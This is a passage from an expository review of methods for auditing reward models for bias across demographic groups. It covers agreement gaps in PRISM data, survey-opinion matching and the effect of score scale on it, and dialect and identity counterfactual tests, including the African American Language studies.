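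The p-values may be too small, because Li and colleagues used Pearson's chi-squared test, which treats every pair as independent evidence. The test that found false gaps in Liu and colleagues' speech simulations made the same assumption. One odd rating can also affect up to three pairs. If the standard deviation between people is 10 points, the variance of a group's rate is about twice what the test assumes, and the error grows if people differ more. Seven of the nine p-values for location are below one in a million, small enough to stay significant after a correction for this, but many of the weaker results for other traits, such as p = 0.03 for one model's age gap, would no longer be significant.

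The test also depends mostly on the large groups, while the gap depends on the two most extreme groups, however small. This is why, for the reward model RISE-Judge, a religion gap of 10.1 points has a p-value of 0.22, while a gender gap of 1.0 point has a p-value of 0.047. The significant results for religion in the other eight models may therefore come from a modest difference between PRISM's 458 Christians and 711 non-religious participants. The audit would have been more useful if it had reported that difference with a confidence interval, calculated from each person's own rate.

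Ties are a smaller problem. When a participant gives two responses the same rating, Li and colleagues' method counts the second as the preferred one, so agreement on that pair is due to chance. Groups with many ties will therefore seem to agree less with any decent reward model. Participants in Africa gave an average rating of 71 and those in the Middle East 61, and people who give many responses the top rating probably produce more ties. It would be easy to drop the tied pairs and see whether the location gap changes.

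### Different prompts

Even a gap too large to be chance may come from what a group asked about rather than its tastes, because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether participants' traits predicted their choice of topic. After they controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men, and Americans asked more about abortion than participants from any other region.

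If a reward model predicts people's choices well on travel and badly on abortion, it will agree less often with Americans for that reason alone. This could explain part of the location and age gaps, but PRISM offers no good way to find out how much. An auditor could compare groups within a topic, but few prompts match exactly. Kirk and colleagues found one cluster of seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had all asked whether God exists. Their preferences varied from person to person, but 14 people are too few to say whether religion was the reason.

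Self-written prompts also make it impossible to estimate agreement ceilings, so a gap between age groups might only reflect differences in how much each group's members disagree with one another.

Li and colleagues offer separate evidence that groups want different things. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of qualities such as creativity and safety, and Black participants tended to give higher ratings to creativity, diversity and personalisation. But these ratings were about AI in general. Chen and colleagues found that people who said a quality mattered to them did not favour responses that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, though they did favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. Differences in stated priorities are therefore a poor guide to how groups will choose between two particular responses.

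### Responses that are too similar

PRISM may also miss real differences between groups, because people can only choose from the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four responses are secular, a religious participant has no way to express this preference.

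To see how often this happens, the study sampled sets of four responses to 60 everyday prompts from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. PRISM's responses came from an earlier set of 21 models, sampled in the same way, and the study found the same lack of variety there.

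This makes a reward model look fairer in an audit than it is. A model that always ranked secular responses above religious ones could agree equally often with religious and non-religious participants if the two kinds of response rarely appeared together. A small gap in PRISM is therefore weak evidence that a reward model serves both groups well.

### Responses written in a group's voice

Li and colleagues' second test avoids some of these problems because every group gets the same questions. In this test, reward models score answers that GPT-4o wrote as a member of each group. The questions covered subjects such as whether to legalise internet gambling, and answers were limited to 50 words.

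Answers written as an American scored −5.30 on average, and those written as a Latin American −6.10. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this difference of 0.8 means that 69 of 100 annotators would choose the American's answer. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −6.94 for a Christian, −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Answers written as a white person scored −5.47, higher than those for any other ethnic group. The differences between marital statuses were not significant.

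These results don't depend on three Sikhs, but real members of a group might also dislike the answers a language model writes as one of them, as with the answers written as a non-binary person. Told to answer as a Buddhist, a language model may bring Buddhism into its answer to a question about gambling, and a reward model may give that answer a lower score for straying from the question. The test is evidence that reward models' scores depend on how a language model portrays people, which could matter when a chatbot adapts its answers to information about a user.

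As a check, Li and colleagues scored statements on civic issues from CIVICS, a collection of texts from governments and other institutions. Italian statements averaged 2.24 and Australian ones 0.65. The researchers take this gap as support for their findings on location, but the support is thin because Canadian statements scored second lowest, whereas GPT-4o's answers as someone from Northern America outside the US had scored second highest. The statements also differ in content, and some are English translations while others are originals.

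### Groups that judge the same responses

If every group judges the same responses, different prompts can't cause a gap, and an auditor with enough votes can estimate ceilings. This design also puts a limit on how large a gap can be. Suppose that 60% of group A and 50% of group B prefer response y1 to y2. A reward model that ranks y1 first agrees with A 10 points more often, and one that ranks y2 first agrees with B 10 points more often. On any pair, the gap is exactly the difference between the two groups, and the model only determines its direction. Over n pairs, then,

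largest possible gap = (1/n) · Σ |p_A,i − p_B,i|

where p_A,i and p_B,i are the shares of A and B that prefer the first response in pair i. A reward model reaches this limit only if it sides with the same group every time.

This gives us another way to judge the PRISM figures. In the data on offensive texts that Wang and colleagues studied, groups typically differed by no more than about 18 points. If the same is true of chatbot responses, a 6-point gap would require a model to side with one group on about two thirds of pairs, which is believable. A 16-point gap would require about 94%, which is hard to believe and is one more reason to attribute the largest religion gaps to chance or to different prompts.

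The Community Alignment dataset makes a shared-prompt audit possible. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same responses, which a model had been instructed to make diverse. Splitting ten votes between groups leaves few in each, so the ceiling for any one pair would be unreliable. Averages over many prompts are more useful if the auditor corrects for the inflation in the ceiling that comes from having few votes. Annotators in different countries often worked in different languages, so groups within a country are easier to compare than countries are.

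The Community Alignment paper also reports a survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the same 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to represent opposing values and a balance between them. On average, about 5,000 people judged each prompt, enough to estimate ceilings for fairly small groups. Preferences varied widely within every country. Most people were near the middle, but a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. An audit by country alone would therefore miss much of the disagreement. The range of English responses from the 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

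DICES, a safety dataset, has fewer people but far more votes per item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe response. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of age and ethnic group. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, 104 remained: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

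Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of each group that gave the group's most popular answer, which is this task's equivalent of the agreement ceiling. This share was significantly higher for white raters and significantly lower for multiracial raters. Small groups tend to look more united than they are, so the size of the multiracial group, which had 13 raters, is unlikely to explain its low share. Latino raters agreed most on a different measure, which corrects for agreement by chance. The order of the groups is therefore uncertain, but the results suggest that ceilings can differ between ethnic groups even when everyone sees the same material.

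The largest split in DICES was between safety experts and ordinary raters, not between ethnic groups. A safety expert's label differed from the majority of raters on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe. A reward model trained on expert labels would therefore disagree with ordinary people of every group. However, DICES can't be used directly to calculate agreement rates, because raters judged one response at a time.

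### Newer evidence

A much larger study supports the finding on age. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and the UK talk to two anonymous models at once and choose between them. A model's rank among the 28 tested differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average across age groups, compared with 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

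Rank is a crude measure because many models were so close that a slight change in taste could move a model several places. But this affects age, ethnicity and politics alike, so it doesn't explain why age matters more. The analysis also estimated the effects of all three traits together, unlike Li and colleagues' audit. Participants again chose their own topics, so different interests could account for some of the difference. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters, though they have released their data.

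If people of different ages prefer different chatbots, a single reward model will probably predict some age groups' preferences less accurately than others', but the study did not test any reward models. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) did not test any either. It compared four small language models with people who had annotated the same social media posts and comments, and reports that the models consistently diverged from some demographic groups. Its measure describes each model only by the posts where its label matched no annotator's, so it can't be converted into an agreement rate.

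Recent studies of reward models have mostly measured something other than agreement with each group's own choices. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) and *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), for example, test whether scores change with the race or gender in a prompt or an image. The nine models in Li and colleagues' audit are built on language models from 2023 and 2024, so its figures may not hold for current reward models. A new audit could take fairly little work, since the choices in Community Alignment are public and an auditor would only need to run the newer models on them.

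## Match with each group's survey answers

In opinion polls, thousands of people of known background answer the same questions, which is rare in preference data. An auditor can have a reward model score the possible answers to those questions and see whose answers the scores resemble. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed this method for language models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, and Yang adapted it to reward models. The results are easy to misread because the match depends on the size of the model's scores as well as how they rank the answers.

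### How the comparison works

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from guns to automation, and the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave. They gave each question to a language model and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer's letter.

A reward model scores responses rather than writing them, so Yang has it score every survey answer as if a chatbot had given it. One question asks whether it will be good or bad for the country when racial minorities make up most of the population. The prompt contains the question and a numbered list of the answers. The reward model scores "A very good thing" as the response, then "A somewhat good thing", and so on. Softmax, the conversion described earlier, divides e^score for each answer by the sum of e^score over all the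 answers, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The auditor then measures how far these are from the shares of a group's members who chose each answer. When the answers have a natural order, Yang follows Santurkar and colleagues in using the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the smallest amount of probability one has to move to turn one set of shares into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. This gives credit for near misses. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that favours "a fair amount" is closer than one that favours "not at all". With N answers, W can't exceed N − 1, so

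match = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

Suppose a group's answers split 40%, 35% and 25%. To get there from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, we move 0.27 from the first answer to the second and 0.16 from the second to the third. W is 0.43, and the match is 1 − 0.43/2 = 0.79.

For answers without an order, Yang uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two sets of shares and M is their average, then

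JSD = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

This is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and the match is one minus the distance.

### Seven reward models

In 2024 Yang ran seven freely available reward models on 493 of the OpinionQA questions and on PRISM. The match with all PRISM participants combined ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia7B. On both datasets, the choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group did.

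The models mostly agreed, however, about which groups they matched best. Yang ranked the OpinionQA groups for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. The correlation averaged 0.67 across all pairs of models. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with strong political ideologies ranked low.

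Agreement between the models was highest for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80). It was much lower for region (0.45) and education (0.42), the two traits in the main finding. Some of the other figures are less informative than they look. US citizenship has only two groups, so any two models rank them either the same way (1) or in opposite ways (−1). Seven models make 21 pairs, and the reported average of 0.05 means that five models favoured one group and two favoured the other. The 0.43 for gender means that six models agreed and one didn't. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. Three of the seven models come from the same project, OpenAssistant, so the seven results aren't independent evidence. On PRISM, the correlations within traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

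Another problem with the PRISM figures is that a prompt there normally has only one person's ratings, and Yang's paper doesn't explain how these became a distribution of opinion. If a participant's favourite response counted as 100% of opinion, a match of 0.93 would require the model to give that response a share of about 99%. No reward model predicts PRISM choices nearly that well. The shares were presumably more even, perhaps proportional to the ratings, in which case a model that scored all the responses about equally would match them well.

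A reward model can have a high match with a group and still often disagree with its members' choices. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, one of the seven models, had a match of 0.85 with PRISM participants. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the choices of PRISM participants from seven countries and found an average agreement rate of 59%, not far above chance.

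### How the size of the scores changes the match

Tripling the scores of 2, 1 and 0 keeps the answers in the same order but changes the shares to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00. The table compares several sets of scores with the answers of two invented groups, A (split 40/35/25) and B (split 80/15/5).

| Scores for the three answers | Shares | Match with A | Match with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
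| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The first three rows all rank the answers in the order both groups prefer, but their match with A rises from 0.60 to 0.96 as the scores shrink. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, the wrong order can match better than the right one. The last row has the wrong order but matches A better than either of the first two rows.

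Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two responses' scores predicts how annotators would split between them. But developers also get larger gaps when their annotators are more consistent or when they train for longer, and neither indicates how many people in a population hold an opinion. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that developers commonly rescale rewards to remove such differences between models. Rescaling could therefore remove some of the range from 0.732 to 0.930 before a language model learns from the scores.

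Yang recognises that the absolute figures depend on the model and puts more weight on the ranking of groups. But the ranking can also change with the size of the scores. In the table, the model matches B better than A with scores of 2, 1 and 0, but matches A better than B when those scores are divided by ten. An auditor could reduce the problem by using half of the questions to find the multiplier that makes each reward model's scores best match the answers of all respondents, and then comparing groups on the other half.

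### Groups with evenly spread answers

The third row matches group A so well because nearly equal scores produce nearly equal shares, and A's answers are spread fairly evenly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this effect in real surveys. They gave 43 language models 25 questions from a US census survey and averaged the results over different answer orders, because the models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled "A". After this correction, the models' answers were closer to an even split than to those of the US population or any state. The models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most even.

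They found the same pattern in the polls behind OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that language models without feedback training best matched people who were moderate, had low incomes, or were Protestant or Roman Catholic. Compared with other groups defined by the same trait, such as income or religion, these groups' answers are spread most evenly across the options. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models matched badly, are spread least evenly.

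Yang's reward models also matched people with low incomes well and people with strong ideologies badly, so the same explanation could apply, even if the models' scores were large. On a four-point scale, a model that puts all its probability on one randomly chosen answer will be 1.5 steps away, on average, from someone who chose an answer at either end, but only one step away from someone who chose a middle answer. Uninformative scores, large or small, will tend to favour groups that avoid extreme answers, and those groups will be the same for different reward models. Nobody seems to have tested this on reward models. An auditor could easily do so by calculating each group's match with an even split across the answers and checking whether the reward models rank the groups differently.

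Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that existing open reward models lean left, and that larger ones lean further left. This doesn't fit easily with less educated Southerners being the best-matched group. A measure that mostly gives high scores for even shares could miss such a lean.

The problem also affects the best-known evidence on countries. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared language models before and after they were tuned to be chatbots, using 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. Llama 2 matched Americans' answers 0.3 points better than Jordanians' before tuning and 4.5 points better afterwards. The US advantage over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Before tuning, Llama 2 matched Nigerians 2.5 points better than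 Americans, but afterwards it matched Americans 3.5 points better. The differences between the US and Germany or Australia did not change significantly.

Other models shifted in similar ways, so tuning probably did something consistent. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that more evenly spread answers also predict a closer match in the surveys these questions come from, and tuning can make a model's answers much less even. One tuned OpenAI model in Santurkar and colleagues' study typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer. The shift towards the US could partly reflect less even answers. Llama 2's developer also never released the version between the two stages of tuning, so the study that measured these shifts can't show how much of Llama 2's shift came from human feedback.

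### Comparing rankings instead of shares

A measure based only on rankings avoids the problem of score size. For each person's survey answer, the auditor can count how many of the other answers the reward model scores lower. Each of the first three sets of scores in the table gives 57.5% for group A and 87.5% for group B, and the reversed scores give 42.5% and 12.5%. Because this measure is an agreement rate, it has a ceiling for each group. The ceilings here are 57.5% and 87.5%, so the 30-point gap comes entirely from disagreement within group A. Such ceilings are easy to estimate from surveys because so many people answer each question.

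Like any agreement rate, though, this measure does not reflect how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a language model extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to generate. An auditor should therefore report both the ranking and the rescaled shares.

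Ryan and colleagues used rankings to study Starling, one of the reward models Yang later tested. They thought multiple-choice answers were too short for a reward model, so they collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and wrote a one-sentence answer to each with a blank for the country. They filled the blank with each of 181 countries and ranked the countries by Starling's scores. Only Morocco had a better average rank than the United States. For 21 countries, Starling's ranking correlated strongly with Americans' opinions in Gallup polls (0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023).

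This is good evidence that the scores favour some countries, but weaker evidence that they reflect American opinion in particular. The study compared Starling only with American polls, and people in many other countries would probably also put Canada near the top and North Korea at the bottom. The match also doesn't show who the annotators were, since Starling's preference data came from GPT-4, an AI model, not a panel of Americans.

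A reward model's opinions can also come from the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten reward models ranked possible one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher. In one case, the same developer had used the same preference data for both, and the top answers were still versions of "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was surprisingly persistent. An auditor who finds that a reward model matches some group poorly therefore can't assume that the annotators caused it.

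### Telling the model who is asking

If a reward model could adjust its scores to the user, a poor default match would matter less. Yang tested this by putting a description of a group before each question, either a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait with its answer filled in. Most of the reward models matched the groups better without the description. The changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. Language models did slightly better in Santurkar and colleagues' version of this test. Most gave answers closer to those of the group in the prompt, but they still matched some groups better than others.

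A description of the user's values may work better than a demographic label. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models about 200 statements of a user's values and four statements of their style preferences, then asked which of two responses the user would like. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without this information to about 75% with it. The task differs from Yang's because the researchers determined the correct choice from the profile instead of asking a real user. Only two of the six models were trained reward models, and the other four were general language models acting as judges.

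### Short answers and full responses

Reward models learn from full responses, so their scores for survey answers like "A somewhat good thing" may poorly predict how they score the paragraphs a chatbot writes. Santurkar and colleagues raised the same doubt about language models. Yang found that the prompt's format had no significant effect on the ranking of answers, but tested only one survey question and no full responses.

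Ghate and colleagues tested opinions in full responses. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of responses to real PRISM prompts, with the two responses in each pair leaning different ways on a question from the World Values Survey. Without information about the user, all six models tested tended to favour responses that gave less importance to God, national pride and authority. The models fell in the secular, self-expressive quadrant of the survey's map of values, which contains 29% of its respondents, while 41% are in the opposite quadrant. The models differed from one another on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people.

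So opinions do affect the scores of full responses, although 24 prompts are a small sample. Style seems to affect the scores more. When the models had a user's full profile and had to choose between a response that fitted the user's values and one that fitted the user's preferred style, they chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. Survey answers barely differ in style, so a survey audit could exaggerate how much opinions matter in ordinary use.

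Oh and colleagues measured both how well a model matched survey answers and how well it agreed with people's real choices. They retrained the DeBERTa model separately for each country, on the choices of PRISM participants from there, and compared the results with national surveys. The table shows the four countries for which they reported both measures.

| Country | Survey match before | Survey match after | Agreement rate before | Agreement rate after |
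|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.83 | 0.93 | 55% | 61% |
| Mexico | 0.84 | 0.93 | 52% | 68% |
| Canada | 0.83 | 0.92 | 60% | 66% |
| Australia | 0.82 | 0.82 | 60% | 60% |

Agreement rates and survey match both rose in Chile, Mexico and Canada and hardly moved in Australia, which suggests that the two measures are related. But the first three countries ended up with almost the same survey match, even though their agreement rates improved by very different amounts. Retraining may have only changed the size of the scores in those three models. Comparing the Chilean model with Canadian survey answers would help settle this. If it matched them as well as it matches Chilean answers, it would not have learned anything specifically Chilean from the retraining.

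Even if a reward model favors certain opinions, the chatbot trained with it may not express them. Ryan and colleagues ranked the same countries using the chatbot trained with Starling, and the order had little in common with Starling's but was much closer to that of Mistral, the language model from which the chatbot was built. They attribute this to the training prompts, which rarely asked for opinions about countries and so gave Starling's scores little chance to change the chatbot's answers. An auditor should therefore choose survey questions on subjects that come up in the training prompts.

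## Scores given to a group's dialect and identity

Speech recognition auditors made their most closely controlled comparison using identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is to keep a text's meaning, change its dialect or the identity of the person in it, and compare the scores. Such tests are cheap because they need no annotators from the group, but without those annotators they can't show what the group prefers.

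### A benchmark translated into African American Language

Mire and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind, on 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. They used the RewardBench dataset without its coding items, which left 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They translated these texts into African American Language (AAL) using software with ten rules that change the grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and ten that change the spelling to match AAL pronunciation.

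Every model was less accurate on the AAL version. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was statistically significant in 12 of the 17 models. A 4-point drop means about 74 fewer correct items. The number of items that changed could be much larger, because items that become correct offset items that become incorrect, so auditors who repeat the test should report both counts.

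One prompt is "Divide 45 by 9". The correct response, translated into AAL, read "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and one reward model scored the wrong answer, 22.5, above it. This is a real mistake because the answer is five in any dialect, but the translation also dropped "is", which made the correct response hard to read. Another prompt asks for help with blood test results. The preferred response agrees to help but recommends a healthcare professional, while the rejected one only offers to help. When both were translated into AAL, a different reward model scored the rejected response higher. RewardBench counts this as an error, but many people might prefer that response, and nobody asked AAL speakers which one they preferred.

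Mire and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the original choices would still hold after translation. The accuracy drop therefore measures consistency across dialects and can't show whose preferences the models capture. Consistency still matters, especially for safety, because a reward model that misses a dangerous response when the spelling changes is a worse safeguard for people who use that spelling. But chatbots mostly answer in mainstream English, so translating only the prompt would make the test closer to what AAL speakers experience.

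### Machine-translated and human-written text

In a second experiment, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of matching AAL and mainstream texts. When the AAL was machine-translated, all 17 models gave it lower scores, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two favoured neither.

The table shows six of the models. The last two columns give the preference in standard deviations, and a positive number means the model favoured mainstream English.

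| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Machine-translated pairs | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | −2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | −4 | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | −5 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | −6 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

RM-Mistral-7B shows that a reward model can strongly prefer mainstream wording without losing accuracy. If a model lowers the score of every AAL text by the same amount, the preferred and rejected responses keep their order. Accuracy falls only when translation into AAL changes the two scores by different amounts.

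The models also rank differently on the two kinds of text. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat has the weakest preference for mainstream English on machine-translated pairs and the strongest on human-written ones. Across all 17 models, the preferences measured on the two kinds of text have a correlation of only about 0.2, so the models an auditor would identify as most biased depend on which kind is used.

The models disagree on human-written pairs partly because they work differently. Five of the 17 are language models tuned directly on comparisons, so their scores are only implicit. Four of these five favoured human-written AAL, three of them more strongly than any other model in the study. Of the 12 ordinary reward models, five favoured AAL, five favoured the other dialect, and two favoured neither.

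The machine-translated text is a weak basis for conclusions about AAL. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Three AAL speakers accepted at least 91.4% of the changes made by each grammar rule, but if 8.6% of changes are wrong, a response with ten changes has only about a 41% chance of containing no errors. The translated responses include spellings such as "rememba", "respeck" and "divusity", which look more like corrupted text than what a chatbot would write for an AAL speaker.

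A dialect classifier trained on tweets hardly recognised the translations as AAL. On average, it gave RewardBench's preferred responses a 0.06 probability of being AAL before translation and 0.10 afterwards, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL. Even the mainstream versions of the human-written texts averaged 0.19. The classifier may work badly on long, formal responses, but these figures suggest that the translations have little in common with AAL as people write it.

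The human-written pairs are also flawed because most are tweets, which the reward models had to score without a prompt, although developers train and use these models with prompts. The tweets were originally in AAL and were rewritten in mainstream English, whereas the RewardBench texts were originally in mainstream English and were rewritten in AAL. If reward models simply gave rewritten text lower scores, mainstream English would score higher on RewardBench and AAL would score higher on the tweets. That fits the results for the nine models that scored human-written AAL higher, but not for the six that scored mainstream English higher.

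So the result found in all 17 models is mainly evidence that they give lower scores to this software's output, and the evidence about AAL itself is mixed. To help separate the two, the auditor could add a control with the same number of words misspelled in ways that belong to no dialect, and check whether scores fall as much.

Yang (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Dialect Tax*, but with language models. The models' accuracy on reasoning problems fell by 3.1 points when the problems were in AAL, but by at most 1.2 points after random changes to the characters or translation into another language. AAL therefore seems to lower language models' accuracy more than random misspelling does. The same may be true of reward models, but nobody seems to have run this control on them.

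### Replying in the user's dialect

Mire and colleagues' third experiment tested whether reward models favour a reply in the user's own dialect. Each model scored an AAL and a mainstream version of the same response, after both a mainstream prompt and an AAL one. All 17 models favoured the mainstream version, by 0.39 to 0.96 standard deviations after mainstream prompts and 0.34 to 0.85 after AAL prompts.

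In 13 models the preference was slightly weaker when the prompt was in AAL. The way the user writes therefore seems to have some effect on the scores, but never enough for a model to favour a reply in AAL. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. However, the AAL replies were again machine-translated, so these results could also come from a reward model that would score a natural AAL reply above a mainstream one.

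*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six language models, all of which assigned higher probability to mainstream English continuations, even after AAL text. When the models had to choose between two continuations after AAL text, most still picked the mainstream one, and Phi-4 did so 60% of the time. But Gemma-3 picked the AAL continuation 63% of the time. Reward models may inherit part of their preference for mainstream English from language models, as they do some of their values, though Gemma-3's choices show that the preference isn't inevitable.

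### Scores for different prompts

Yang also tested ten more recent reward models on about 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem appeared once in mainstream English and once in AAL, with the same correct answer as the response. The score differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation for any type of problem, and their direction varied. Correct answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in mainstream English, while answers to planning problems scored higher when it was in AAL.

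Yang also had the models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence about dialect, because the words also differ in meaning, and "calculate" is a strange answer to the question in any variety of English.

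A deeper flaw in the results on the reasoning problems is that scores for different prompts have no common scale, so a higher score under the mainstream version of a problem may not mean anything. Adding a constant to every score under one prompt also doesn't affect a language model trained with the scores, since training compares responses to the same prompt.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* shows how to avoid this problem. The study used 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. All the prompts were requests for which this difference should not affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored each response under both versions of its prompt. The researchers kept only responses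 that didn't mention race or gender in a way that would need changing for the other version.

The same response scored 0.24 higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person, and also 0.24 higher when it mentioned a man. Those averages could simply be constants that training ignores. But responses written for the white version gained 0.331 under that version, while responses written for the Black version gained only 0.153. If W and B are the two prompts, and y_W and y_B are responses written for them, then

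[r(W, y_W) − r(W, y_B)] − [r(B, y_W) − r(B, y_B)] = 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178

Each bracket compares two responses under one prompt, so any constant added to both scores cancels. The remaining 0.178 means the reward model favours responses written for the group in the prompt, even when the group should make no difference. If two responses tied under the Black version, the model would predict a 54–46 split in favour of y_W under the white version. The gender figure is larger, at 0.291, and would turn a tie into a 57–43 split.

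This preference affects training. When the researchers trained a small language model with Skywork's scores, its responses to the two versions became less alike. Three language model judges also rated its responses lower for consistent tone and for assuming the same level of ability in everyone. The experiment used only one reward model, and a language model decided which prompts should get the same answer for everyone, following a policy that experts helped write. Still, of the tests on text in this section, this one gives the clearest evidence that a reward model's reaction to identity can change what a chatbot writes.

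*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) avoids the scale problem differently. It leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of a response. Reward models' preferences shifted, but it is odd for a chatbot to introduce itself this way, and annotators would have had few chances to judge such responses. The paper acknowledges that the added sentences don't reflect how people write to chatbots and presents them as a way to isolate the effect of such cues.

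Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, deliberately used different prompts for different groups. They argue that groups ask different questions, so a fairness test that gives everyone the same prompts will miss some kinds of unfairness. Their groups are specialists in eight academic fields, including physics, mathematics and economics. They collected 2,000 papers from each field and had eight reward models score each paper's abstract as a response to a request to write an abstract for its title. They reasoned that a fair model should give every field the same average score, since experts had written all the abstracts.

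In every model, scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. The published statistics imply that the field explained between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores. But the titles differ as well as the abstracts, so the scores have no common scale. Abstracts from different fields may also differ in length or notation. The study also doesn't involve anyone's preferences, because a physicist who writes an abstract isn't choosing between two responses.

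Song and colleagues also report that the best reward models are the fairest, but this result depends on how they measured the gap. They divided the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring fields by the model's average score. If two fields average 2 and 1, the gap is 67% of the average. Adding 100 to every score reduces it to 1% without changing the model's predictions. Nemotron-4-340B, the top model on RewardBench at the time, had the second-smallest gap on this measure. It had the second-largest differences between fields on the study's other statistic, which adding a constant to every score doesn't change.

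### Image reward models

Image generators also have reward models, which score how good an image looks or how well it fits a prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* tested several of them on sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Two models trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked images of white people highest. VQAScore ranked white people above Black people when the prompt was positive and below them when it was negative. For prompts about occupations, scores also tended to follow the share of women in each occupation.

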